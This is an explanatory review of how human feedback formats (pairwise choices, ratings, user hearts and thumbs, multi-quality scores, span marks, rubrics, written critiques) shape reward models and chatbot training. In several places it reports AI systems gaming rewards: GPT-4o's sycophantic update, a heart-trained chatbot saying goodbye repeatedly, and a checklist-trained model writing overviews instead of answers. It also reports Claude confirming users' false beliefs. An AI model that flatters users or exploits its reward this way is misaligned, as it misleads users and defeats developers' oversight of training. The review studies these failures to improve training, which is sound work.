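The curve σ is flat at both ends, so replies whose probability is already far from the reference point in either direction have little effect on KTO training. DPO, by contrast, makes its largest updates on the pairs the model fits worst. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the flat ends make KTO less likely to learn from mislabelled replies, but also less likely to learn from correctly labelled replies that are hard to learn.

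To compare the methods, the researchers split each pair into one "good" and one "bad" example. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one reply from each pair. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, KTO was ahead by only 0.4 points. In another experiment, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples, and KTO still beat DPO trained on the full data.

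Most of these labels had started as comparisons, however, so "bad" often meant "worse than its partner" rather than below an annotator's cutoff. The experiment closest to labelling replies one at a time used one reply per prompt and 72% less data from OpenAssistant, a dataset that volunteers wrote and ranked. KTO won 63.1% of comparisons with reference replies, against 60.0% for DPO on the full data, each with a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The results are good evidence that training does not need pairs, but much weaker evidence that isolated labels from real annotators are as good as comparisons.

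### Several explanations for one label

The annotator marked the burn reply "bad" because of the ice. Someone who sees only the label could explain it in many other ways:

- The reply is too short for a medical question.
- It gives orders and shows no sympathy.
- It does not ask how large the burn is.
- It should have used numbered steps.
- It should have sent the user to a doctor straight away.

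A reward model has the same problem. Training adjusts its parameters to predict the labels across the whole dataset, and it is more likely to learn easily detected features, such as the length and tone of every reply, than advice to put ice on burns, which appears in only a few.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined training data behind several widely used reward models. When only one reply in a pair contained a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only lists would minimize the Bradley-Terry loss by scoring replies with lists log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 higher. A chatbot trained against that model could then raise its score by 0.64 on any prompt by adding a list, even where the annotators would have preferred prose.

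The researchers then rewrote replies to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Models picked a different reply from the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. On jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They disagreed less on lists, which both reward models and people strongly preferred.

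The choice of data can greatly affect a reward model's accuracy even when the format and the training method stay the same. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on their English annotations and another on their multilingual ones. When a correct reply and a subtly wrong one were both short, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong reply was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%.

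Oddly, the chatbot trained with the English model scored higher on the Arena Hard benchmark, at 87.0 against 69.8 for the one trained with the multilingual model. But a language model grades Arena Hard, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such graders overvalue length too. Some of the 17-point gap may therefore reflect a bias toward long replies that the English model and the grader share.

Simply penalising length causes errors of its own, because longer replies are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer reply. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the rejected reply was always the one with the exaggerated feature. This cut disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of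 the disagreement remained.

Giving the annotator better instructions does not necessarily help. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between replies under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement with the user. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see and correct this because their reward model scored a list of named traits, whereas an ordinary reward model would have spread the same preference over billions of parameters.

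### Ratings and comparisons of the same replies

The format of a label should hardly matter if the label only measures a reply's quality. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with replies from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. People and GPT-3.5 rated single replies from 1 to 7. Separately, they judged pairs of the same replies and could call them equal. The researchers turned the ratings into choices, so that a reply rated 5 beat one rated 4, and compared these with the direct judgments of each pair.

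| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| All disagreements | 59.4% | 58.0% |

The two totals above follow from the paper's detailed tables, but its introduction swaps them, giving 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5.

Only a quarter of the human disagreements are outright reversals, in which the two formats produced opposite winners. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same reply 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5, not far above the 50% expected from chance. Some of GPT-3.5's ties are artificial, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the replies.

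The replies probably made agreement difficult because they all came from one model and about 80% were rated above 4. Pairs with inconsistent verdicts were also closer in perceived quality than other pairs. In one pair, the people comparing replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Both complaints are reasonable, and whether people rated or compared the replies affected which complaint decided the verdict.

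Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca wrote 64 replies to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. Evaluators judged the selected replies against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people chose between replies, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the ratings-trained one and 45.1% with the choice-trained one. When people rated replies instead, the ratings-trained model improved on Alpaca alone by 5.0 points and the choice-trained model by 4.3. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator.

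Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on that format. The evidence is much stronger for choices than for ratings. With 553 prompts, chance typically moves a win rate by about 2 points, so a lead of 0.7 points is weak evidence. Perhaps the choice-trained model was better and the ratings were too coarse to show it. Either way, a developer who trains a model on choices and reports a win rate from choices is using the test that makes the model look better.

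Ratings miss differences that people can see. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating them and by comparing them. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they came from ratings (0.697). The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. Ratings were still useful for establishing what a 2 or a 4 means, which comparisons cannot do. Comparisons had a clearer advantage here than when Dsouza and Kovatchev's students judged chatbot replies, but paintings may be better suited to side-by-side viewing.

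Comparisons also pick up differences that should not count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used language models as judges and rewrote the losing reply in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of comparisons, but when they scored each reply separately, the order changed in only 9% of cases. A format that detects few differences of any kind would also do well on this test. In a second dataset, however, the researchers had made the replies equal on the one quality being judged, so a tie was the correct result. The judges gave tied scores 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

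Choices between two replies can also be unstable when the replies differ only slightly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave two sets of replies average scores only 0.19 points apart on a ten-point scale. It still picked winners when comparing replies directly, but often changed its picks when asked again. But comparisons can also reveal a bias that doesn't appear in scores. One of the speech-judging models in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) gave louder and quieter recordings the same scores, yet chose the louder one in 59% of pairs.

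Comparisons therefore seem to emphasize whatever differs between two replies. This is what a developer wants when the only difference is the sentence about ice. But if the replies are equally accurate and one is more confident, the annotation will mostly reflect the difference in confidence.

### Thumbs and hearts from users

Unlike paid annotators, who judge every reply they are given, users judge only when they feel like it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emojis that users of Meta AI can leave on a message. Users put a heart on about one message in a thousand, so the label carries at most about 0.01 bits of information per message. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them to end a conversation warmly.

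The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts best predicted whether users would come back. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who like a chatbot may both click more and return more.

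Meta trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most users who leave no heart have expressed no opinion. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. The team then trained a version of Llama 3 on this reward mixed with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and tested it on live users.

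Users left 9.7% more hearts when training gave hearts a small weight, and 28% more when the weight was three times as large. The larger increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The replies became more cheerful, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight, which sometimes answered several unclear messages in a row by saying goodbye each time.

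In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Users had presumably liked the conversation before the goodbye, but they put the heart on the goodbye itself. The reward model therefore learned a pattern that was accurate in the data but useless for deciding how to write.

A click also records how a user feels at the time. Someone told to put ice on a burn may feel relief within a minute and give the reply a thumbs-up before any damage to the skin is visible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, found that users gave more favourable ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or wrote messages to a partner that the user sent unchanged. Some users wrote back that they regretted sending such messages,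 but most of those who had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement still held it, so a thumbs-up from them would be sincere.

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished rolling out an update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

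The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but user feedback as a whole can favour agreeable replies. The company's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. This account makes the thumbs reward a likely contributor, but OpenAI published no experiment that isolated its effect by removing only that reward. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the general mistake on too much focus on short-term feedback.

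OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. The tests' measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users could approve of the same flattery that had been rewarded in training. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had reacted well. It has since added such tests and committed to letting qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

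## Scores on several qualities, marked passages and rubrics

In training data, a thumbs-up for flattery looks the same as a thumbs-up for sound advice. Developers can tell the two apart if annotators make several specific judgements of a reply instead of one overall judgement. Annotators can score each quality separately, mark individual passages, or check the reply against a list of criteria written for the prompt.

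### Five scores from 0 to 4

For Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, about 200 annotators scored 37,120 replies on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes the guidelines, which define every level from 0 to 4. Higher scores are better for the first three qualities, but the best level of complexity or verbosity depends on the user. Complexity runs from words a child understands to an expert's vocabulary, and verbosity from the shortest possible reply to a long-winded one.

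The definitions matter most for telling adjacent levels apart. A reply that scores 2 for correctness mixes correct and incorrect information, while one that scores 3 may leave out a little but contains nothing false or misleading. The burn reply therefore can't score above 2 as long as it recommends ice, however good its other sentences are. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is whether details are missing, so the same scale measures accuracy at one step and completeness at the next.

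The guidelines also include scored examples. In one, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences, and the reply only copies the passage's first sentence. It gets 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence, which shows annotators that an unhelpful reply can still be fully coherent.

A single annotator scored each HelpSteer reply, without comparing it with others. For the next version, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators and had at least three score each reply. Each annotator scored both replies to a prompt, one after the other, so that a much better reply would get a clearly higher score. The team also clarified the guidelines for unusual cases, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three closest judgements of each reply. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and then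 to 0.791 after the team discarded the most contested replies.

Part of this rise comes from the filtering, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. Kappa for coherence reached only 0.428, probably in part because nearly all replies were coherent (the average score was 3.64 out of 4), which left annotators few real differences to agree on.

A Llama 3 reward model with 70 billion parameters picked the better reply in 66.1% of RewardBench comparisons when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. Both datasets score replies on the same five qualities, so the format can't explain the difference. HelpSteer2's extra annotators probably helped, but its replies also came from stronger and more varied models.

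### From five scores to one reward

A regression reward model predicts the scores themselves rather than which of two replies wins. In HelpSteer2, the model reads the prompt and reply, and a final layer converts its internal state at the end of the reply into five numbers. Training minimises the average squared error:

loss = (1/5) Σₖ (predicted scoreₖ − annotators' scoreₖ)²

If the annotators gave the burn reply 2 for correctness and the model predicts 3.5, the squared error for that score is 2.25.

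These predictions have a fixed scale, so a predicted correctness of 4 is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt, whereas Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues also argue that a model with a separate output for verbosity is less likely to rate a reply as better just because it is longer.

Reinforcement learning still needs one reward, so developers multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Suppose two replies to the burn prompt both leave out the ice, but the short one also omits when to go to hospital, which the long one includes only after several paragraphs.

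| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 3 |
| Correctness | 3 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 4 |
| Reward with weights 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0 and 0 | 6.15 | **6.95** |
| Reward with weights 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.4 | **6.30** | 5.90 |

The long reply scores higher than the short one with the first weights and lower with the second, although the annotators' scores are the same. Both sets of weights come from HelpSteer2. The team used the first to train chatbots and the second to test the 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench. It chose them by searching for weights that worked well on RewardBench, so the 88.8% is slightly inflated, though five weights can't be fitted closely to nearly 3,000 comparisons. A developer also can't learn from a benchmark whether someone with a burnt hand would prefer the short reply or the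 thorough one.

Developers can avoid choosing weights by training the chatbot on the scores themselves. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on replies paired with their scores, then specified the scores they wanted for new replies. Raising the requested verbosity score increased the average reply length from 422 to 1,125 characters.

### Rewards for each passage

A correctness score of 2 doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages and incorrect or unverifiable facts in answers written by T5-large, a small model even then. The annotators also noted whether each answer as a whole left out information.

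Two annotators seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore judged facts by the sentence, relevance by the part-sentence (divided at commas and semicolons) and completeness by the whole answer. They trained a separate reward model for each type of error and paid out its reward at the end of each segment:

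reward at a token = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(segment that ends there) − β log(p/p₀)

*k* runs over the three reward models, *w* is each one's weight, and *R* is +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error. For the completeness reward model, *R* is instead a score for the whole answer. The last term penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original probability *p₀* for that token.

With the researchers' usual weights and accurate reward models, the burn reply would gain 0.5 for factuality at the end of each of the first, second and fourth sentences and lose 0.5 at the end of the sentence about ice. It would gain 0.3 for relevance after each of its five part-sentences, and 0.3 times its completeness score at the very end. Ordinary RLHF would give the whole reply one reward, so the algorithm would need many samples to link mentions of ice to lower rewards.

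For comparison, the same annotators judged all six pairs among four answers to each question, and the researchers used these preferences for ordinary RLHF. Each task took about six minutes per question. Evaluators then compared 200 answers from each trained model. They found the answer from the model trained on marked errors more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They judged it better overall in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and worse in 24.5% (49 answers), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

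Separate rewards also conflict. Raising the weight on the relevance reward from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, but also less factual and less complete. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of its source passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly but invented facts.

### Rewriting what the annotator disliked

Marked passages can also show a model what to rewrite. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answer difficult questions about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked reasons from a list. On average, they marked 0.5 liked passages and 4.7 disliked passages per reply.

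The same model then rewrote its reply from left to right, correcting one disliked passage at a time. If an annotator had marked the ice and the vague advice about seeing a doctor in the burn reply, the second version would replace the ice and the third would also clarify when to see a doctor. Each version and the one before it form a preference pair that differs mainly in one disliked passage. The 277 annotated replies produced 1,303 such pairs.

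The researchers fine-tuned the model using this material in different ways. Four people made 263 comparisons of the resulting replies, and GPT-4 made 2,898 more. The Elo ratings in the table summarise the results, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Elo from people | Elo from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final versions as example replies | 1377 | 1353 |
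| Choices between two sampled replies | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit preferred to the original | 1525 | 1435 |
| Final version preferred to the original | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version preferred to the last (277 pairs) | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version preferred to the last (all 1,303 pairs) | 1634 | 1629 |

With human evaluators, the stepwise pairs beat ordinary choices by 169 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 73%. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 4 to 247 points, because there were so few comparisons, but GPT-4's judgments also clearly favored the stepwise pairs. The intermediate versions contributed little. Pairing only the original with the final version worked almost as well, with no statistically significant difference.

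The experiment has no condition in which the model revised its replies without seeing any marks. Some of the gain may therefore come from revision itself, which needs no annotator. CH-Wang and colleagues list model-made marks and tests on larger models as future work.

Marking passages in a pair of replies and choosing between them took 455 seconds, against 419 seconds for choosing alone. Marking added little time, evidently because most of it went into reading the question and both replies. But agreement on exactly which passages to mark was negligible, compared with a kappa of 0.47 for the choices. The researchers regard the disagreement as variety of opinion, since nobody had to mark every fault. That is plausible, but it means a supervisor can't use agreement on the marks to detect careless work.

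Nearly identical pairs also cause problems in training. DPO can make both replies in a pair less probable. It sometimes degenerated badly on the stepwise pairs, so the team used a related loss for those pairs.

### Rubrics written for one prompt

A rubric breaks a judgement into written criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that score broad qualities from "atomic" ones, whose criteria ask whether something is true of a reply and not how much. An atomic rubric for the burn prompt might have four criteria:

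- The reply says to cool the burn under running water (essential, weight 1.0).
- It avoids harmful treatments such as ice or butter (pitfall, 0.9).
- It says when to see a doctor (important, 0.7).
- It suggests a suitable painkiller (optional, 0.3).

These weights follow Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. With *c* equal to 1 for a criterion that the reply meets and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

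reward = Σ w c / Σ w

The burn reply meets the first and third criteria, so its reward is 1.7 / 2.9 = 0.59. Replacing the ice with paracetamol raises the reward to 1.

A rubric falls between a label and a critique because its criteria are text and its verdicts are categorical. Four yes-or-no verdicts carry at most four bits, but anyone who reads the criteria knows what each bit refers to. The same rubric applies to every reply to its prompt, while a critique is written about only one, so rubrics suit reinforcement learning, where the chatbot may produce 16 replies to a prompt in one round. Unlike a rubric, however, a critique can describe an error that the rubric's author did not foresee.

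Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which a model grades replies against rubrics written by physicians. In every version in the table, GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by grading each reply from 1 to 10. The versions differed only in what GPT-4o mini received along with the prompt and reply.

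| What the judge also saw | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The test itself uses rubrics, so it favours them to some extent. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method improved on plain grading by at most 7% in relative terms.

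All three rubric results come from a judge that read the criteria and gave a single grade. The researchers also tried combining separate yes-or-no verdicts with the formula above, which did less well overall. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics didn't hurt performance. In this experiment, the words of the rubric seem to have mattered more than the separate verdicts.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of written criteria by using the same judge throughout. A model with 72 billion parameters compared pairs of replies from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, and the researchers trained the chatbot with DPO on the results. The untrained chatbot scored 78.1 on InFoBench, which measures how many of a prompt's requirements a reply meets. Training lowered the score to 76.1 when the judge gave one overall score, but raised it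 to 80.0 when the judge scored four fixed qualities and to 84.1 when the judge used a checklist written for each prompt. The judge scored each checklist item from 0 to 100, and a program checked some items, such as required keywords.

The title overstates the result, though, because a conventional reward model produced a much better chatbot on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. Early versions of the checklist method also taught the chatbot to exploit its reward by sometimes writing an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the reply address the request directly.

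Criteria that suit every prompt tend to be too vague to help. Gunjal and colleagues' fixed list, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. For long research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general rubrics written by people predicted human preferences barely better than chance. A model trained to write rubrics for each question produced ones that predicted those preferences correctly about 65% of the time.

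Even specific rubrics can miss what experts value. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess work on 30 legal tasks, both by scoring it with task-specific rubrics and by choosing between two pieces. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each piece at one of three intended levels of quality. The ranking from the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from their rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

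Choices and rubric scores differed much less on single judgements, where choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%. Averaging about 50 choices per task turned a modest advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. The result also depends on how the researchers created the quality levels. If their prompts changed the structure or persuasiveness of a piece more than its content, scores on a content rubric would hardly differ.

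Chen and colleagues describe a more general weakness, which is that a good reply and an excellent one get the same score if both meet every criterion. The short and long replies in the earlier example would both score 1 on the burn rubric. A weighted sum also ignores how criteria depend on each other. A reply that recommends an unsuitable painkiller shouldn't get credit for stating the correct dose, but it will if the dose is a separate criterion.

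### Do annotators judge the parts separately?

Scoring qualities separately is worthwhile only if the scores provide different information. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.85 in HelpSteer and 0.943 in HelpSteer2, where correctness alone accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to better writing. When nearly all replies are coherent, helpfulness depends largely on accuracy.

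Annotators might also form an overall impression and then fit the scores to it, which psychologists call a halo effect. A high correlation between scores doesn't prove this, because replies that are good in one way tend to be good in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, therefore used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality, then measured the correlation that remained between a rater's scores for different traits. For one group of trained human raters it was 0.00 to 0.07, so people can judge qualities separately under good conditions.

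Crowdworkers often give factual errors little weight when they score overall quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of workers check 900 texts, mostly written by models, for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt had much smaller effects. A developer who trained only on the overall scores would therefore penalise a chatbot much more for refusing a reasonable request than for inventing a fact.

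Separate labels let the developer correct that balance by giving factual errors more weight, but only if annotators label them accurately. To test this, the researchers paired some prompts with replies that the same model had written to different prompts. If the burn reply appeared under a request for a product description, annotators should call it irrelevant, but its medical content would be no less accurate. The annotators correctly rated such replies as less relevant and did not change their judgements of repetition and formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. Their poor opinion of the reply had apparently affected their other judgements.

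Tone had a similar effect. The researchers told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Workers missed more factual errors in the authoritative replies. They reported more factual errors in the cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew their own hypothesis, so their labels are not a perfect standard. Still, a factuality reward trained on labels like the workers' would give higher scores to a confident tone, even though the labels are supposed to measure only accuracy.

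### Keeping the parts apart

Hosking and colleagues recommend precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators, though they expect some ambiguity to remain. HelpSteer2 used all three and achieved high agreement, but its scores for helpfulness and correctness were also the most closely correlated. Annotators who share an overall impression will agree on every quality, so agreement does not show that they judged the qualities separately.

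Having annotators score every reply in a batch for correctness before they start on coherence may help more, because it leaves less opportunity to copy one score from another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has model judges decide one criterion at a time, citing research on halo effects in human ratings that goes back to 1920. Giving each quality to a different person separates the judgements further, but each person has to read the reply, so if reading takes most of the time, scoring five qualities costs nearly five times as much. A developer could use a separate annotator only for factual accuracy, where Hosking and colleagues found both the lowest agreement and the clearest effect of tone.

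An annotator who has to highlight a false sentence before lowering the correctness score can't lower it just because the reply is irrelevant. This requirement does little about confident errors, because annotators don't notice them. Annotators also need time and sources to check claims, and a way to report that they couldn't check them. The HelpSteer2 form includes a "not confident" option for correctness, for when an annotator can't verify key information.

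Developers can also measure the spill-over in their own projects by mixing in replies that were written for a different prompt, as Hosking and colleagues did. If an annotator's factuality scores fall along with the relevance scores, the annotator is not judging the two qualities separately.

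## Written critique used to correct replies

In a written critique, an annotator can explain how to correct a reply, which isn't possible with a score or a highlighted passage. The most direct way to use a critique is to have a model rewrite the reply based on it, then train the chatbot to give the rewritten reply, called a refinement, on its first attempt. For the burn reply, the training data would pair the user's question with a refinement that recommends paracetamol, and would leave out both the advice about ice and the critique of it.

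### From critique to refinement to training

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call this method imitation learning from language feedback. They tested it on short summaries of Reddit posts, using versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters:

1. A version of GPT-3 that can follow instructions summarises a post.
2. An annotator writes a critique of the summary's most important shortcoming.
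3. The same model gets the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five refinements.
4. The researchers ask the model, in five different wordings, whether each refinement makes the improvement the critique asked for. They keep the refinement with the highest average score.
5. They fine-tune the original GPT-3 to write the chosen refinement from the post alone.

The score in step 4 comes from the model's probabilities for its two possible answers, and the main loss in step 5 is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning:

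score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

loss = −log π(chosen refinement | post)

The researchers derive this loss from an ideal distribution in which a summary's probability grows exponentially with its quality. Nobody can sample from that distribution, so they use refinements, whose distribution should be closer to the ideal than that of the model's first attempts. Keeping only the best refinement is the limiting case, in which it gets all the probability even if it is only slightly better than the others.

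For each of the 5,000 training posts, the annotator also wrote their own summary and chose between two other model summaries, so the researchers could compare critiques with other annotations of the same posts. Evaluators ranked the resulting summaries of 698 new posts.

| Model | Preferred to a person's summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the uncorrected model summaries | 27.3% |
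| GPT-3 fine-tuned on people's summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Refinements beat people's summaries as training data by 2.4 points in win rate. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, though refinements were also ahead with smaller training sets. It is still surprising that refinements did as well, because people's summaries were generally better. The researchers found that GPT-3 learned to predict refinements more accurately than people's summaries, probably because a model had written the refinements.

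Choices between summaries were at least as useful as critiques. The researchers trained a reward model on the choices and had it pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following model. This beat every fine-tuned model that wrote a single summary, but it required writing 64 summaries for every post. The method in the last row combines both kinds of annotation. Its score of 50.8%, from a separate round of evaluation, is about level with people.

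The team also checked how much of the improvement came from the critique, a control that CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment with marked passages lacked. Evaluators preferred the revised summary 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a critique and 63.9% of the time when it had one. Choosing the best of five refinements made with a critique raised this to 69.1%. Revision alone therefore accounted for about half of the 19.1-point gain over 50%.

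*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) presented the first version of the method and reported roughly human-level summaries from only 100 critiques. In the larger experiment, using 100 critiques produced worse summaries than the instruction-following model wrote without fine-tuning. The researchers had written the earlier critiques themselves and often said what the new summary should include, while the hired annotators in the larger experiment wrote more varied critiques.

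Code is a cleaner test because a computer can check whether a refinement works. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) used beginners' Python problems and CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. In their example, a program should add up every other number in a list but adds up all of them. The critique points this out and suggests going through the list in steps of two. The refinement changes `sum(lst)` to `sum(lst[::2])`, passes the tests and goes into the training data.

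CodeGen-Mono was poor at following critiques, so the researchers first trained a copy of it on 44 repairs written by people. They gave this refiner critiques for 128 other problems, none of which CodeGen-Mono had solved in 30 attempts. It produced a working program for 78 of them. Fine-tuning CodeGen-Mono on those 78 programs raised its success rate on 100 test problems from 26% to 36%. Fine-tuning on people's repairs instead raised it to 33%, and using the dataset's own solutions lowered it to 22%, perhaps because they included more code to which the model assigned low probability.

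Annotators earned $23 on average for a critique and a repair, which took them 27 minutes. The researchers count 122 critiques as training data, 44 for the refiner and 78 for the final model. This count excludes the 50 critiques from which the refiner never produced a working program, though a developer would have to pay for those too.

### HelpSteer3: separate critics and editors

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques of replies to much more varied prompts, covering general conversation, science, programming and 13 languages. Two contracting firms recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Science and programming tasks went to people with relevant degrees or experience. Annotators could look up facts online but not use language models.

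Each annotator read two models' replies to a prompt and wrote a critique of each reply, in 2 to 10 sentences and 50 to 250 words. Every critique had to open by calling the reply "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful. This fixed opening adds a grade to the free text, so a program can compare annotators' verdicts.

The team kept the three critiques of each reply whose verdicts were closest, as it had with HelpSteer2's scores, because an annotator who disagreed with the rest had usually made a mistake. The remaining data covers 81,642 replies, and the critiques average 438 characters, about the length of the burn critique.

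A separate group of annotators edited the replies using the critiques. They received only replies of middling quality, since a perfect one needs no editing and a useless one needs rewriting from scratch. Many early editors ignored the critiques and changed what they personally disliked. Their edits tended to shorten the replies, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. The team had people redo this work. Editors also summarised their changes, and a Llama model compared each summary with the critiques so that the team could drop any critique the editor hadn't used. This left 14,461 edited replies, with an average of 2.3 critiques each.

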